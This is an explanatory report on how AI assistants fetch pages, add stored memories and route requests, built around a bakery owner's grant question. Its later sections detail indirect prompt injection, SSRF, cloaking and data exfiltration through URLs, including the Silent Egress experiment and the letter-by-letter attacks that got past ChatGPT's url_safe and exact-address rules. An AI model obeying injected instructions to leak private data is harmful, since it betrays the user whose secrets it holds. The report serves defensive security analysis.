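# How AI assistants prepare a user's request: fetching web pages, adding stored memories and routing to specialised agents

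## What happens between a user's message and the answer

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot is a language model with ordinary software around it. The model reads and produces text, and the software determines which text it reads. The user's own words may be a small part of that text. Before the model starts answering, the software may open a web page that the user linked to, look up facts saved from earlier conversations, or pick one of several models with different tools. Preprocessing is everything that happens to a request before the model or agent that will answer it begins, whether fixed code does the work or a model chooses what to do.

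Assistants need preprocessing because messages are often incomplete. GDP Labs' *Preprocessing*, part of the documentation for a chatbot platform called GLChat, gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France and then types "What about Germany?" The second question is unclear unless the software supplies the first. LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, lets developers write a function that runs when the user presses Send and can alter the message before it reaches the model. One function in LM Studio's *Examples* adds the current time to the start of every message. The program saves the altered version in the chat history, where it stays even if the user later disables the function.

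### A request from a bakery

The owner of a bakery types "Read https://example.org/grant and tell me whether I should apply". The assistant has stored from earlier conversations that she runs the bakery with one colleague and still owes $18,000 on an equipment loan. The assistant can call a web reader, a document writer and an email agent.

Suppose that it works through a fixed sequence. Code scans the message, finds the address, fetches the page and keeps the readable text. More code searches the stored memories, which are information about a user that the assistant keeps between conversations, and selects the two that look relevant. A router, the component that chooses which model or agent handles a request, picks a general-purpose model that can use all three tools. The software then joins everything into one text, roughly like this (the wording is invented):

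| Label | Text in the prompt | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | You help small businesses. Use a tool when the task needs one. | The assistant's developer |
| Tools | Web reader: opens an address. Document writer: drafts a file. Email agent: reads and sends email. | The assistant's developer |
| Stored memories | Runs a bakery with one colleague. Owes $18,000 on an equipment loan. | The assistant's software, from earlier conversations |
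| Web page | Grants of up to $10,000 for food businesses with fewer than five staff. Applicants must declare outstanding loans. | Whoever controls example.org |
| User's message | Read https://example.org/grant and tell me whether I should apply | The bakery owner |

The system prompt is the developer's standing set of instructions, which the software loads ahead of the user's words and usually keeps out of the user's sight. The middle column as a whole is what fills the model's context window, the single sequence of text a model reads when it produces its next output. (Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the output itself as part of the window too.)

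In real products, the user's request can be a tiny share of the text the model receives. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes an illustrative session of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The session loads about 7,850 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, before the user types a 45-token request. About 680 of the loaded tokens are notes Claude Code kept from previous sessions. Space is seldom the constraint now that several of Anthropic's models accept a million tokens, but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context window fills, so developers still have a reason to load text selectively.

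Once the prompt is ready, the model might answer that the bakery qualifies and that the owner will have to declare the loan. Or it might produce a tool call, a structured request to the surrounding software, for example to open a second page with the full eligibility rules. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. An agent is a model that works in this loop and chooses its own next step. The email agent in the example is also a sub-agent, a model with its own instructions, context and tools that does part of a task for another model. If the owner asked the assistant to send her accountant a summary, the main model would write the email agent a short task description and wait for its result.

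The right-hand column of the table is for human readers only. The model receives the text without any enforced record of who wrote which part, and a label such as "Web page" is just more text. As David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, language models predict the next token from everything so far and have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. So if whoever controls example.org adds a sentence addressed to AI assistants, the model may act on it. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in outside content as if the user had given them. In David C's example, a recruiting tool uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him.

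A candidate who cheats his way to an interview does limited damage. The harm could be greater with the bakery owner's assistant, which has private information about the loan and can use an email agent. An injected instruction could try to make the assistant send that information to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration.

### Fixed pipelines and designs where the model decides

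In the walkthrough, code always fetches the page and recalls memories. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, calls this kind of system a workflow, in which code written in advance fixes the path through models and tools, whereas in an agent the model directs its own process. In a workflow, the grant page enters the prompt because a programmer wrote a rule about web addresses. An agent fetches the same page only if the model reads the owner's message and calls the web reader. That fetch is not strictly preprocessing, since the answering model has already started, but the page's text enters the same context window.

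Microsoft 365 Copilot prepares a request in a fixed order. According to Microsoft, it first "grounds" the user's prompt by adding relevant material from the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to see, then sends the result to the model. In Copilot Chat, Microsoft says, the prompt first goes to an orchestrator, the program or model that divides up a task and coordinates the parts, and is then grounded in web results from Bing.

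Anthropic's guide recommends the simplest design that does the job. It favours workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended tasks where nobody can foresee the number of steps. It also warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

Whether fixed code or the model fetches pages also affects security. With fixed code, the user's message alone determines which addresses the software opens. If the model chooses the pages, the text of the first is already in its context window when it picks the second, so whoever wrote the first page can influence what happens next. Fixed code avoids this risk but has a drawback. A pipeline that fetches every link it finds will also open the links in a suspicious email that a user pasted in to ask whether it was a scam. A model could process the question first and not open them.

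The terms "fixed" and "model-decided" describe individual steps better than whole assistants, because many products combine the two. GLChat's standard pipeline runs in a set order, but GDP Labs' *Standard RAG* documents a setting that lets an agent decide how to carry out the web search step. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and the model answers from them.) It also describes the reverse, in which an agent can call a whole fixed pipeline as one of its tools.

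### The order of steps in three systems

GDP Labs' *GLChat Pipeline* lists input processing first, then safety, then context enrichment. Input processing includes a URL stage, which extracts the content of any link in the message. GLChat uses the word "preprocessing" more narrowly than this report does, for a later stage that loads the conversation history, retrieves memories if that feature is on, rewrites the message as a query that makes sense by itself, and checks whether GLChat has recently answered something similar. If it has, GLChat gives the user the cached answer and skips the rest of the pipeline.

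GDP Labs says the safety check examines the raw user input. The bakery owner's sentence would correctly pass. But the URL stage has already put the grant page's text in a separate field, which the check, as described, does not cover.

GDP Labs' *Routing* describes how GLChat routes a request in two steps. GLChat first reads the chatbot's configuration and chooses a destination, either a pipeline or an agent, then applies that decision after preprocessing. If an administrator has set up the chatbot with agents, the owner's request goes to an agent regardless of what she writes or what the page contains.

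*reSpeaker Clip AI Chat System Architecture*, from the hardware maker Seeed Studio, describes a voice assistant that searches the user's stored memories on every request and puts up to five of them before the user's words. A router then picks one of three paths. It first checks for keywords such as "calendar", "reminder" or "to-do", which send the request directly to an agent with tools. If no keyword appears, a model classifies the request with a single word: "simple" for plain chat, "context" for the agent with tools, or "persona" for an answer in a style that the user asked for. Any other output counts as "simple".

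Seeed Studio describes the simple path as chat without context, but prompts on that path still include memories because the software adds them before the router runs. If the memory search found the owner's loan, the loan would be in the prompt on all three paths. On the tool path, the agent can also search past conversations when it judges that it needs them.

Omi is an assistant that answers questions about a user's recorded conversations, calendar and connected accounts. Before Omi retrieves any memories, a small, fast model classifies whether the message needs personal context, according to Omi's *Chat System Architecture*. Greetings and general-knowledge questions go to a model with no tools or retrieved memories. Messages that mention "I" or "my", or that refer to last week, go to an agent with at least 22 tools and a limit of ten tool calls per question. Messages to a "persona" app,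 which answers in character, take a third path.

The bakery owner wrote "whether I should apply", so Omi would probably send her request to the agent. Her loan would be added to the prompt only if the agent called the memory tool, which Omi describes as the one for questions such as "What do you know about me?" The agent may not call it for a question about a grant. Omi keeps private facts out of more prompts than the reSpeaker design does, but it is more likely to give advice that overlooks the loan.

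### What the order changes

A router chooses an agent using only the text it receives. Suppose the bakery's assistant fetched the grant page first and then gave the router both the message and the page. If the page told applicants to email a form by a certain date, the router might choose the email agent, even though the owner only asked for advice. This could happen by accident, but an attacker who controlled the page could also word it to send the request to whichever agent had the most useful tools.

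GLChat currently avoids this because it reads the destination from configuration before it opens any link. GDP Labs plans to change this with "smart routing", which would analyse the content and intent of each message to choose a suitable pipeline or agent. It had not yet built this when it wrote the documentation. If the analysis ran after preprocessing, where GLChat now applies its routing decision, the router would have access to the fetched page. Developers can exclude the page by giving the router only the words the user typed. In the bakery's case, those words don't mention money, debt or an application form, so the router would have very little information to base its choice on.

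Memories can also affect routing. The reSpeaker keyword check scans the transcript of what the user said. If it scanned the combined text, including memories, a single memory about the owner's calendar would send every request that recalled it to the tool path. Seeed Studio's description does not specify whether the classifying model, which runs when no keyword matches, also receives the memories.

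The order of steps also affects searches. When ChatGPT works with an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that relevant saved memories may shape these queries. If a user has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The memory improves the results, but it can also send a fact from an earlier conversation to another company. OpenAI states that it does not share the user's IP address or account information with these providers. This makes the query harder to link to a person, but the query still contains the fact.

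Few people would mind about the restaurant, but the bakery owner might mind a search for grants open to small bakeries with outstanding loans, even though it probably finds her better options. If the assistant searched before retrieving her stored memories, the query would contain nothing from them, but the results would fit her less well.

Careful ordering mainly protects the intermediate steps, because the memories, the fetched page and the user's message may all share one context window once the answering model starts. If that model can call tools, its next search query or email can draw on any of them.

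### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is misled into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory. A user got it to overwrite the company's billing file by naming that file as the destination for debugging output. Hardy wrote that the compiler served two masters and could not keep the authority it had from each apart.

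Hardy proposed fixing the compiler by having users supply a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, instead of just a file name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would then have had no capability to supply. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix and calls them "inherently confusable", because the words of every party arrive in one sequence and the model cannot reliably identify whose authority each sentence carries.

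He argues from how the models work that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". He accepts that some techniques, such as marking outside text as data, make attacks harder, but he rejects relying on them. He advises developers to constrain the system's actions with ordinary code outside the model, and to judge the danger by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. For the bakery, that means asking what someone who controls example.org could do with access to the owner's email.

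## Fetching a web page and putting its text in the prompt

The bakery owner's assistant needs the text at example.org before it can give useful advice about the grant. A fetch takes one address and returns the content there, while a search takes a query and returns a list of addresses, often with a short extract from each page. An automatic preview is a fetch that software makes because a link appeared in a message, even if nobody asked to read the page. Chat apps use previews to show a title and picture under a link. PPC Land's *Google Messages bot arrives to preview links in your chat threads* reports that Google runs a dedicated fetcher for these previews.

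Search and fetch often work together. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude fetches a page when a request contains its address. If the user names a document but gives no address, Claude searches for it first, provided the developer has turned search on. Claude answers general questions, such as one about good practice in software design, without fetching.

### From the address to the prompt

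A typical fetch of the bakery owner's link goes like this:

1. The software finds the address, either by scanning the message or by reading the model's tool call.
2. It checks that the address is well formed and that its rules permit the fetch.
3. It looks up example.org in the domain name system, which returns the numeric address of a server.
4. It connects to that server and requests the page.
5. If the server replies with a redirect, which points to a different address, the software returns to step 2 with the new address.
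6. It extracts readable text from the reply.
7. It shortens or filters the text if there is too much.
8. It inserts the result into the context window.

Anthropic and Google both offer developers a ready-made tool for this. Google's *URL context* documents the one for its Gemini models. The two differ in ways that can change the answer a user gets:

| | Anthropic's web fetch | Google's URL context |
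|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | A cached copy or the live page | Google's index, or the live page if the index has no copy |
| Formats | Text and PDF | Text, PDF and images |
| Size | The developer can set a limit in tokens, and the tool cuts off the rest | 34 MB per address |
| Number of pages | No default limit | 20 addresses per request |
| Links on the page | Claude can open them in later fetches | The tool does not open them |

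Either tool may use a stored copy of a page instead of contacting the website. Anthropic warns that its cached text may not match the latest version, and Google Cloud's *URL context*, which covers Google's tool for business customers, warns that some indexed text may be stale. If the grant's deadline moved yesterday, the bakery owner could get the old date. Anthropic's tool attaches a retrieval time to each result, and a developer can show that time to the user.

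A fetch can also fail without an obvious error. When Anthropic's tool cannot open a page, the API still returns a success status code and puts the error inside the response. A developer who checks only the status code will mistake the failed fetch for a successful one.

When the software contacts the site, the site's operator receives the whole address, including any parameters (the values after a question mark). Anthropic notes that publishers may keep these parameters. If an attacker runs the site and gets an assistant to put private data in the parameters, the attacker receives the data as soon as the request arrives, whatever the page contains.

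Fetched text usually takes up much more of the context window than the user's question. Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average 10 kB web page, 25,000 for a 100 kB documentation page and 125,000 for a 500 kB research paper in PDF. In an example in Google's documentation, the user's prompt takes up 27 tokens and the fetched material 10,309. *Key Findings for Gemini's URL Context Tool, Raw*, by the tester rhyannonjoy, reports measurements of about 3,100 tokens for one page and 111,326 for twenty. At twenty pages, the fetched text made up nearly 99% of the total.

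Developers can control this by cutting pages short, but the cut falls in the same place whatever the text says. If the rule about declaring loans comes after the cut, the model will advise the bakery owner without it. Anthropic's newer version of the tool lets Claude write code that filters the page before its text enters the context window. This works well for pulling one table out of a long report. But Claude has to decide what is relevant before it has read the whole page, so the filter may remove an exception that appears in an unexpected place.

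Limits on size and time also protect the fetcher from hostile pages. In an April 2026 blog post about hidden instructions on the web, Google described a site that tried to lure AI readers to a second page, which sent an endless stream of text.

### What extraction loses

Many websites send a nearly empty page and then use JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, to load the content. Anthropic's tool does not support such pages. If the grant's website works this way, the assistant may get only a heading and a menu, even though the bakery owner would see the full rules.

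Layout can also be lost. For example, a table of grant amounts by business size makes little sense as a run of numbers. According to PPC Land's *Google URL context tool now supports PDF analysis and scaled production use*, Gemini's tool interprets tables and document structure in PDFs as well as extracting their text.

Plain-text extraction also removes the evidence that a sentence was invisible. A visitor won't notice white letters on a white background, but an extractor keeps the letters and discards the colour, so the sentence looks like any other in the extracted text.

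In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took 100 different injected instructions from real websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. Models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it, and 0.2% with the server's raw reply.

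Some of that difference comes from models failing to produce an answer. HTML and raw replies caused errors in 20.3% and 25.8% of runs, respectively, because they were too long for some models' context windows. Snapshots caused errors in only 3.5% of runs, so they give the fairer comparison with plain text. This comparison suggests that preserving structure helps a model ignore hidden instructions.

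Extraction also has a security benefit. About 70% of the injected instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in places that browsers never display, such as code comments, page metadata and HTTP headers, which the server sends before the page. An extractor that keeps only the body text discards most of these. The instructions that get through are written as ordinary page text and hidden with styling.

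### Whether fetchers obey robots.txt

Website owners can publish a robots.txt file listing the parts of a site that each automated program may visit, but the file cannot block a program that ignores it. Google distinguishes between crawlers, which discover and scan sites automatically, and fetchers, which typically make a single request on behalf of a user. Its common crawlers always obey robots.txt when crawling automatically, but Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file because a user requested the page.

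OpenAI gives the same reason for ChatGPT-User, the name under which ChatGPT visits pages for its users, and says that robots.txt rules "may not apply". PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's earlier documentation said they did. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity's user-triggered fetcher generally ignores robots.txt, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect it. Search Engine Journal also reports that ChatGPT-User opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed it by name.

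The companies' reasoning is plausible in the bakery owner's case, since she could have opened the page in her own browser, but it's weaker for automatic previews. PPC Land describes the Google Messages fetcher as user-triggered because a person who shares a link expects a preview, but the recipient didn't share the link and may have no interest in the page. If the recipient's assistant reads the preview, a stranger has chosen some of the text in its context window.

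### Server-side request forgery

A fetcher usually runs on a company's server, which may be able to reach internal databases and administration pages that outsiders cannot. Many cloud servers can also reach a metadata service, which has a fixed internal address and may give temporary passwords to programs running on the server. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets the fetcher to open one of these internal addresses. For example, the attacker could ask an assistant to summarise the page at the metadata service's address, and the answer might include the passwords.

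The obvious defence is to refuse internal addresses, but the check is easy to get wrong. The software has to:

- accept only web addresses, because an address that starts with "file://" can refer to a file on the server's own disk;
- look up the host name and check the numeric address it returns, since anyone can register a harmless-looking name that points to an internal machine;
- connect to the same numeric address that it checked, because whoever controls the name can change where it points between the check and the connection;
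- repeat all of this after every redirect.

Running the fetcher on a separate network with no route to internal machines is a sensible further precaution, because a mistake in the checks then exposes less.

Google's tool does not support addresses on the local machine or private networks, or tunnelling services such as ngrok, which give a private machine a public address. According to Mintlify's *Web fetch*, the fetch tool in Gemini's command-line program accepts only addresses starting with "http://" or "https://". The program also has a fallback for when Google's tool is unavailable, and a fallback like this needs the same checks as the main tool.

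### Silent Egress

An attacker can also have an assistant send data to an ordinary public server, which a check for internal addresses would not stop. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay tested this attack in *Silent Egress* (February 2026), using web pages that an assistant previews automatically. They compare it to server-side request forgery, except that the attacker writes an instruction in plain language and the model constructs the request.

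The study mainly concerns text that the user did not ask for. A web page's metadata includes a title and a short description, which the page's owner writes for search engines and link previews. The bakery owner asked for the page at example.org, but she probably doesn't know it has a description, and she won't see it in her browser. If a stranger emails her a link and her assistant previews it, she hasn't asked for any of the text. Lan and colleagues call hidden instructions that arrive through automatic steps like these "implicit prompt injection", and treat it as a type of indirect prompt injection.

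The model cannot reliably act on this difference because it receives all the text as one sequence. Lan and colleagues call this "context flattening".

#### The experiment

Lan and colleagues built an agent around qwen2.5:7b, a small model that runs on a local computer, and gave it a tool for making web requests. They put secrets, such as an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), in its context window. The user always asked the agent to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside server, presented as a routine check.

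They put the instruction in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instruction told it to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1% (the abstract gives 0.89). In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never did. When the instruction asked for the whole secret, its location in the page made little difference. Through a direct link, the attack worked every time when the instruction was in the title, body or link text, and in 96.7% of runs when it was in the description. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a safety check that read only the answer would have missed them.

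The 88.1% figure is for requests that reached the attacker, some of which may not have contained a secret. If we add up the results for each combination, the first request contained sensitive data in about 61% of all runs. The figure was 96.7% when the instruction asked for the whole secret and 26.3% when it asked for pieces. Lan and colleagues take the lower figure as evidence that splitting a secret helps an attacker avoid detection. But they count any fragment of a secret, so the lower figure could also mean that the small model often failed to follow the more complicated instruction. They don't report how often all four pieces arrived.

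The paper's figures for split secrets also contain an error. It reports that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26.3% of runs but in the first three requests in 15.8%, which is impossible because the first three include the first. The detailed results match the 26.3%, so the 15.8% is probably wrong.

#### Which defences worked

Lan and colleagues then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, an instruction in the page body that asked for the whole secret. They ran each condition 30 times:

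| Defence | Agent tried to send a request | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
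| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

Warning the model to ignore instructions from web pages helped somewhat, but tagging the page text without the warning had no effect. The warning alone and the warning with tags differed by three runs, which is too few to mean much. The list of permitted domains worked because ordinary software enforced it after the model had made the wrong decision. This is good evidence for David C's advice to put constraints in code outside the model.

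The results for the filters are harder to interpret. The filter for suspicious addresses blocked any path containing words such as "collect", which appears in the paper's example attack address. A real attacker would choose a different word. The agent made no attempts when the filter for random-looking strings was on, so that filter had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such strings when monitoring is active, but they do not explain how the model would know about it.

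The test was also easy for the permitted list to pass, because the attacker's domain was obviously not on it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get past the list through a compromised site on it or a trusted site that redirects visitors elsewhere.

#### How far the result generalises

Lan and colleagues describe their setup as deliberately favourable to the attacker. They used one small model with a minimal system prompt and placed the secrets in the context window beforehand. A commercial assistant may be better trained to resist injected instructions and may not give the model access to passwords. The 88% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT or Claude would leak data.

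Lan and colleagues argue that larger models could be more vulnerable, because being better at following instructions and using tools might also make them better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found the opposite pattern with plain text, where small models followed injected instructions in 8.0% of runs, against 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. However, their models had no tools, and the instructions came from ordinary websites, whereas Lan and colleagues wrote theirs to fit the agent they were attacking. Neither study establishes how a large model with tools would respond to an instruction written specifically for it.

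Khodayari and colleagues found six runs in which a model identified the injected instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

### Injected instructions on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues also measured how common these instructions are. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After removing articles and tutorials that only discussed the subject, they confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages. Those pages make up roughly one in 124,000 of the 1.2 billion addresses searched. They came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample, though Khodayari and colleagues call the practice widespread.

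They then added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Only 13 were meant to extract a system prompt or other secrets. More than half, 8,469, were meant to make a model produce nonsense, while 4,093 were objections to the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text. A further aim, found in 3,096, was to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. Site operators had placed 78% of the instructions. Much of this seems to come from people who are resisting scraping and have little reason to trust robots.txt.

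Link previews can also contain instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found 221 instructions in page metadata, many of them in fields that messaging and social media apps use to build these previews. An assistant that reads only the preview would still receive the instructions in those fields.

Google reached a similar conclusion in an April 2026 post, based on its own search of Common Crawl. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses in AI answers and attempts to keep AI agents away. It found few attempts to steal data, and those were unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be from a very small base.

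There is some disagreement about how organised this activity is. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on multiple domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of instructions. But people copying snippets from each other would produce the same pattern.

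Both searches of Common Crawl started from known phrases, so they would miss an attacker who avoided those phrases. The archive also leaves out most pages that require a login, including much of social media.

### Pages that serve AI fetchers different text

A website can also show one page to people and another to AI systems, which is called cloaking. This is not difficult, because fetchers normally identify themselves. ChatGPT's requests carry the name ChatGPT-User, and Google publishes the IP addresses of its user-triggered fetchers. Site owners need this information to recognise genuine visitors and block impostors, but an attacker can use it to add a hidden instruction only when an assistant requests the page. If the bakery owner opened example.org herself to check the assistant's advice, she would not see the instruction.

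Khodayari and colleagues say their method could not detect cloaking aimed at AI agents, because a site can serve a harmless page to Common Crawl's crawler and a different one to an agent. When they revisited pages in January 2026, about 34% of the instructions that had been in the pages' HTML elements were gone. The owners might have removed them, or the sites might have been serving different text to automated browsers. The researchers reloaded pages in an ordinary browser window and checked them by hand, but this would not reveal an instruction that a site shows only to a particular company's fetcher.

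When Gemini's tool takes a cached page from Google's index, it gets the version the site served to Google's crawler earlier, which may differ from what the site would serve to a live fetch. A developer could detect crude cloaking by fetching each page twice, once under the assistant's name and once as an ordinary browser, and comparing the results. This would double the number of requests and raise many false alarms, because pages without cloaking also change with the visitor's location, the advertising and the time of day.

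## Which addresses the assistant may open

A web address can leak private data, because the site's operator receives the whole address of every request. Suppose a hidden instruction gets the bakery owner's assistant to open attacker.example/collect?loan=18000. The attacker can then read the loan figure in the server's log, even if the assistant's answer discusses only the grant. The user may never notice, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), because the request can happen in the background while software loads an image or previews a link.

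A single web address can hold a lot of private text. Anthropic's fetch tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters, which leaves about 200 after a typical domain name.

A developer could tell the model never to reveal private data, but how well this works depends heavily on the wording. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested agents that held a confidential value and read untrusted content. A confidentiality policy that banned disclosure "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9% to 0%. When the policy named specific behaviours but lacked that general clause, the agents leaked the value 48.8% of the time. Limits enforced by ordinary software avoid this problem because they apply regardless of the model's output.

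### Four origins of an address

Software can judge an address by the reputation of the site or by where the address came from. A URL provenance rule uses the second test. Addresses reach an assistant in four main ways:

- **The user types it.** The bakery owner chose example.org/grant herself. If she pastes in an email, though, its sender chose the addresses in it.
- **A search returns it.** The address was in a search index before the assistant asked, although the assistant's query affects which addresses come back.
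- **A fetched page contains it.** The page's author chose the address, and the server may have generated it a moment ago for this visitor.
- **The model composes it.** The address can contain anything in the context window.

The last of these is the most dangerous, because the private data can go straight into the address. Attackers have also found ways to use the other three, though they look much safer.

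### Lists of permitted domains

A domain allow-list permits any address on a listed site, regardless of where the address came from. Such a list worked in the "Silent Egress" test by Lan and colleagues, but only against a domain that was not on it.

Redirects are a common way around a list of allowed addresses. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a flaw on claude.com that let an address of a certain form forward visitors to any site on the web. Google Ads checks the host name of an advertised link, so an attacker could buy an advert that displayed a genuine claude.com address and sent people elsewhere. A fetcher can check each redirect against the list, but this doesn't help when the user's browser opens the link.

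A site on the allowed list can also receive stolen data itself. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* demonstrated this by sending data to Anthropic's own API, which Claude's code-running environment could reach and whose domain any sensible list would include.

Anthropic's tool automatically includes subdomains, so a developer who lists a web-hosting company's domain may also permit every customer site under it. Anthropic warns that a Cyrillic letter can make a false domain look identical to a real one.

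An allow-list works well for a company assistant that needs four known websites. The bakery owner wants to ask about any grant she comes across, so she would need a very long list or see constant warnings. OpenAI argues that frequent warnings teach people to click through without thinking.

### ChatGPT's earlier checks

OpenAI's first defence for ChatGPT judged web addresses by both their reputation and their origin. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported data leaks through web addresses in early 2023, and OpenAI added a check called url_safe that December. OpenAI did not explain how it decided that an address was safe, so outsiders had to work it out by testing.

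Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports that url_safe considered the reputation of the domain, any subdomain or parameters, and the conversation so far. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* describes early checks that accepted a bare domain but rejected unfamiliar subdomains, probably because a subdomain can easily encode data. The checks accepted any subdomain of google.com and any path on openai.com.

Tenable found that url_safe always accepted bing.com. Bing wraps its search results in tracking links, which start at bing.com and redirect to the listed site. Anyone with a page in Bing's index therefore had a link to it that url_safe would accept. Nobody could alter these links, so a single link could not carry a secret. Tenable got around this by putting a page for each letter of the alphabet in Bing's index and having ChatGPT display the links that spelled out the secret. This was one part of a longer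 attack chain.

Tenable reported the gap in December 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) lists six requests for an update between December and March, and only one response in that time, a message in which OpenAI added another person to the conversation. In July 2025, OpenAI told Tenable that it had improved the check, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025).

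According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI also made ChatGPT open addresses only exactly as it received them, so it refused to add parameters even when told to. Radware's Zvika Babo got around this rule with an email containing a ready-made address for each letter and digit and for a space. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it read the email, looked up private data and spelled it out by opening the address for each character in turn.

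Requests can arrive out of order, so Babo also made a separate address for each character in each position. For a block of ten characters, this takes 260 addresses for letters and 100 for digits. Radware reported a 100% success rate for an upgraded version of the attack in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that OpenAI restricted ChatGPT from opening links from emails unless they are in a well-known public index.

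### OpenAI's argument for public addresses

In January 2026, OpenAI described a general rule based on the same idea. An independent crawler, with no access to any user's conversations or account, records the addresses it finds on the public web. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, the software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it hasn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also accepts any address that the user enters directly, for the rest of the chat.

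OpenAI's argument has three steps:

1. The crawler recorded this address, so the address existed independently of the user's conversation.
2. An address that existed independently is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.
3. Fetching it is therefore unlikely to leak those secrets.

The first step holds as long as the crawler never collects addresses from conversations. Even then, the address may still be harmful, because an attacker can publish pages and wait for the crawler to find them.

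The second step is also reasonable, because if the model appends the owner's loan balance and business name to an address, someone else is very unlikely to have already published the identical address. OpenAI's rule would stop the attack described at the start of this section unless the user approved the address.

The third step is weaker. An address may contain nothing private, but the assistant's choice to open it can still reveal something. Suppose an attacker has one public page for each letter. If the assistant opens the page for "h" because its owner's password begins with "h", the attacker can learn that letter from the request. Tenable's and Radware's attacks both worked this way.

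OpenAI's stated aim for its rule is to stop an agent from quietly leaking user data "through the URL itself". It does not claim that the rule makes browsing safe. Rehberger reports that OpenAI's accompanying technical paper also discusses the letter-by-letter attack.

### How much the choice can reveal

The possible leak has a simple upper limit. Suppose the assistant may open any of N addresses, and the attacker can see every request and the order in which requests arrive. One fetch has N possible outcomes, two fetches have N × N, and k fetches have N multiplied by itself k times. The attacker can therefore learn at most

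k × log₂ N bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The formula ignores timing and early stopping. For instance, an attacker who controls a single permitted address still learns whether the assistant opened it, and when.

Ten random letters contain about 47 bits. The table gives the smallest number of fetches that could carry them:

| Permitted addresses | Bits per fetch | Fetches for ten letters |
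|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Impossible |
| 2 | 1 | 48 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 3 |

Provenance rules don't stop every leak, but they greatly reduce how much data each request can carry. If the model can compose an address with 200 free characters, each from a set of 64, one request can carry 1,200 bits. An attacker limited to 26 fixed addresses would need 256 fetches to get the same amount. A user or a monitoring program is much more likely to notice 256 fetches than one.

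But a short secret can leak in only a few fetches. A six-digit login code contains about 20 bits, so leaking it takes five fetches if the assistant can choose among 26 addresses each time, or two if it can choose among 1,024. If an attacker had published pages numbered from 1 to 1,000, an injected instruction could ask the assistant to open the page matching the user's debt in thousands of dollars. The bakery owner's assistant would open page 18, and the attacker would learn the size of her loan from one visit to a public address.

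Embrace The Red notes that anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, one for each letter and digit. An attacker could extend the vocabulary to thousands of pages and put the code in the injected instruction. A longer code takes up more of the context window and gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so real attacks will usually leak less than the limit.

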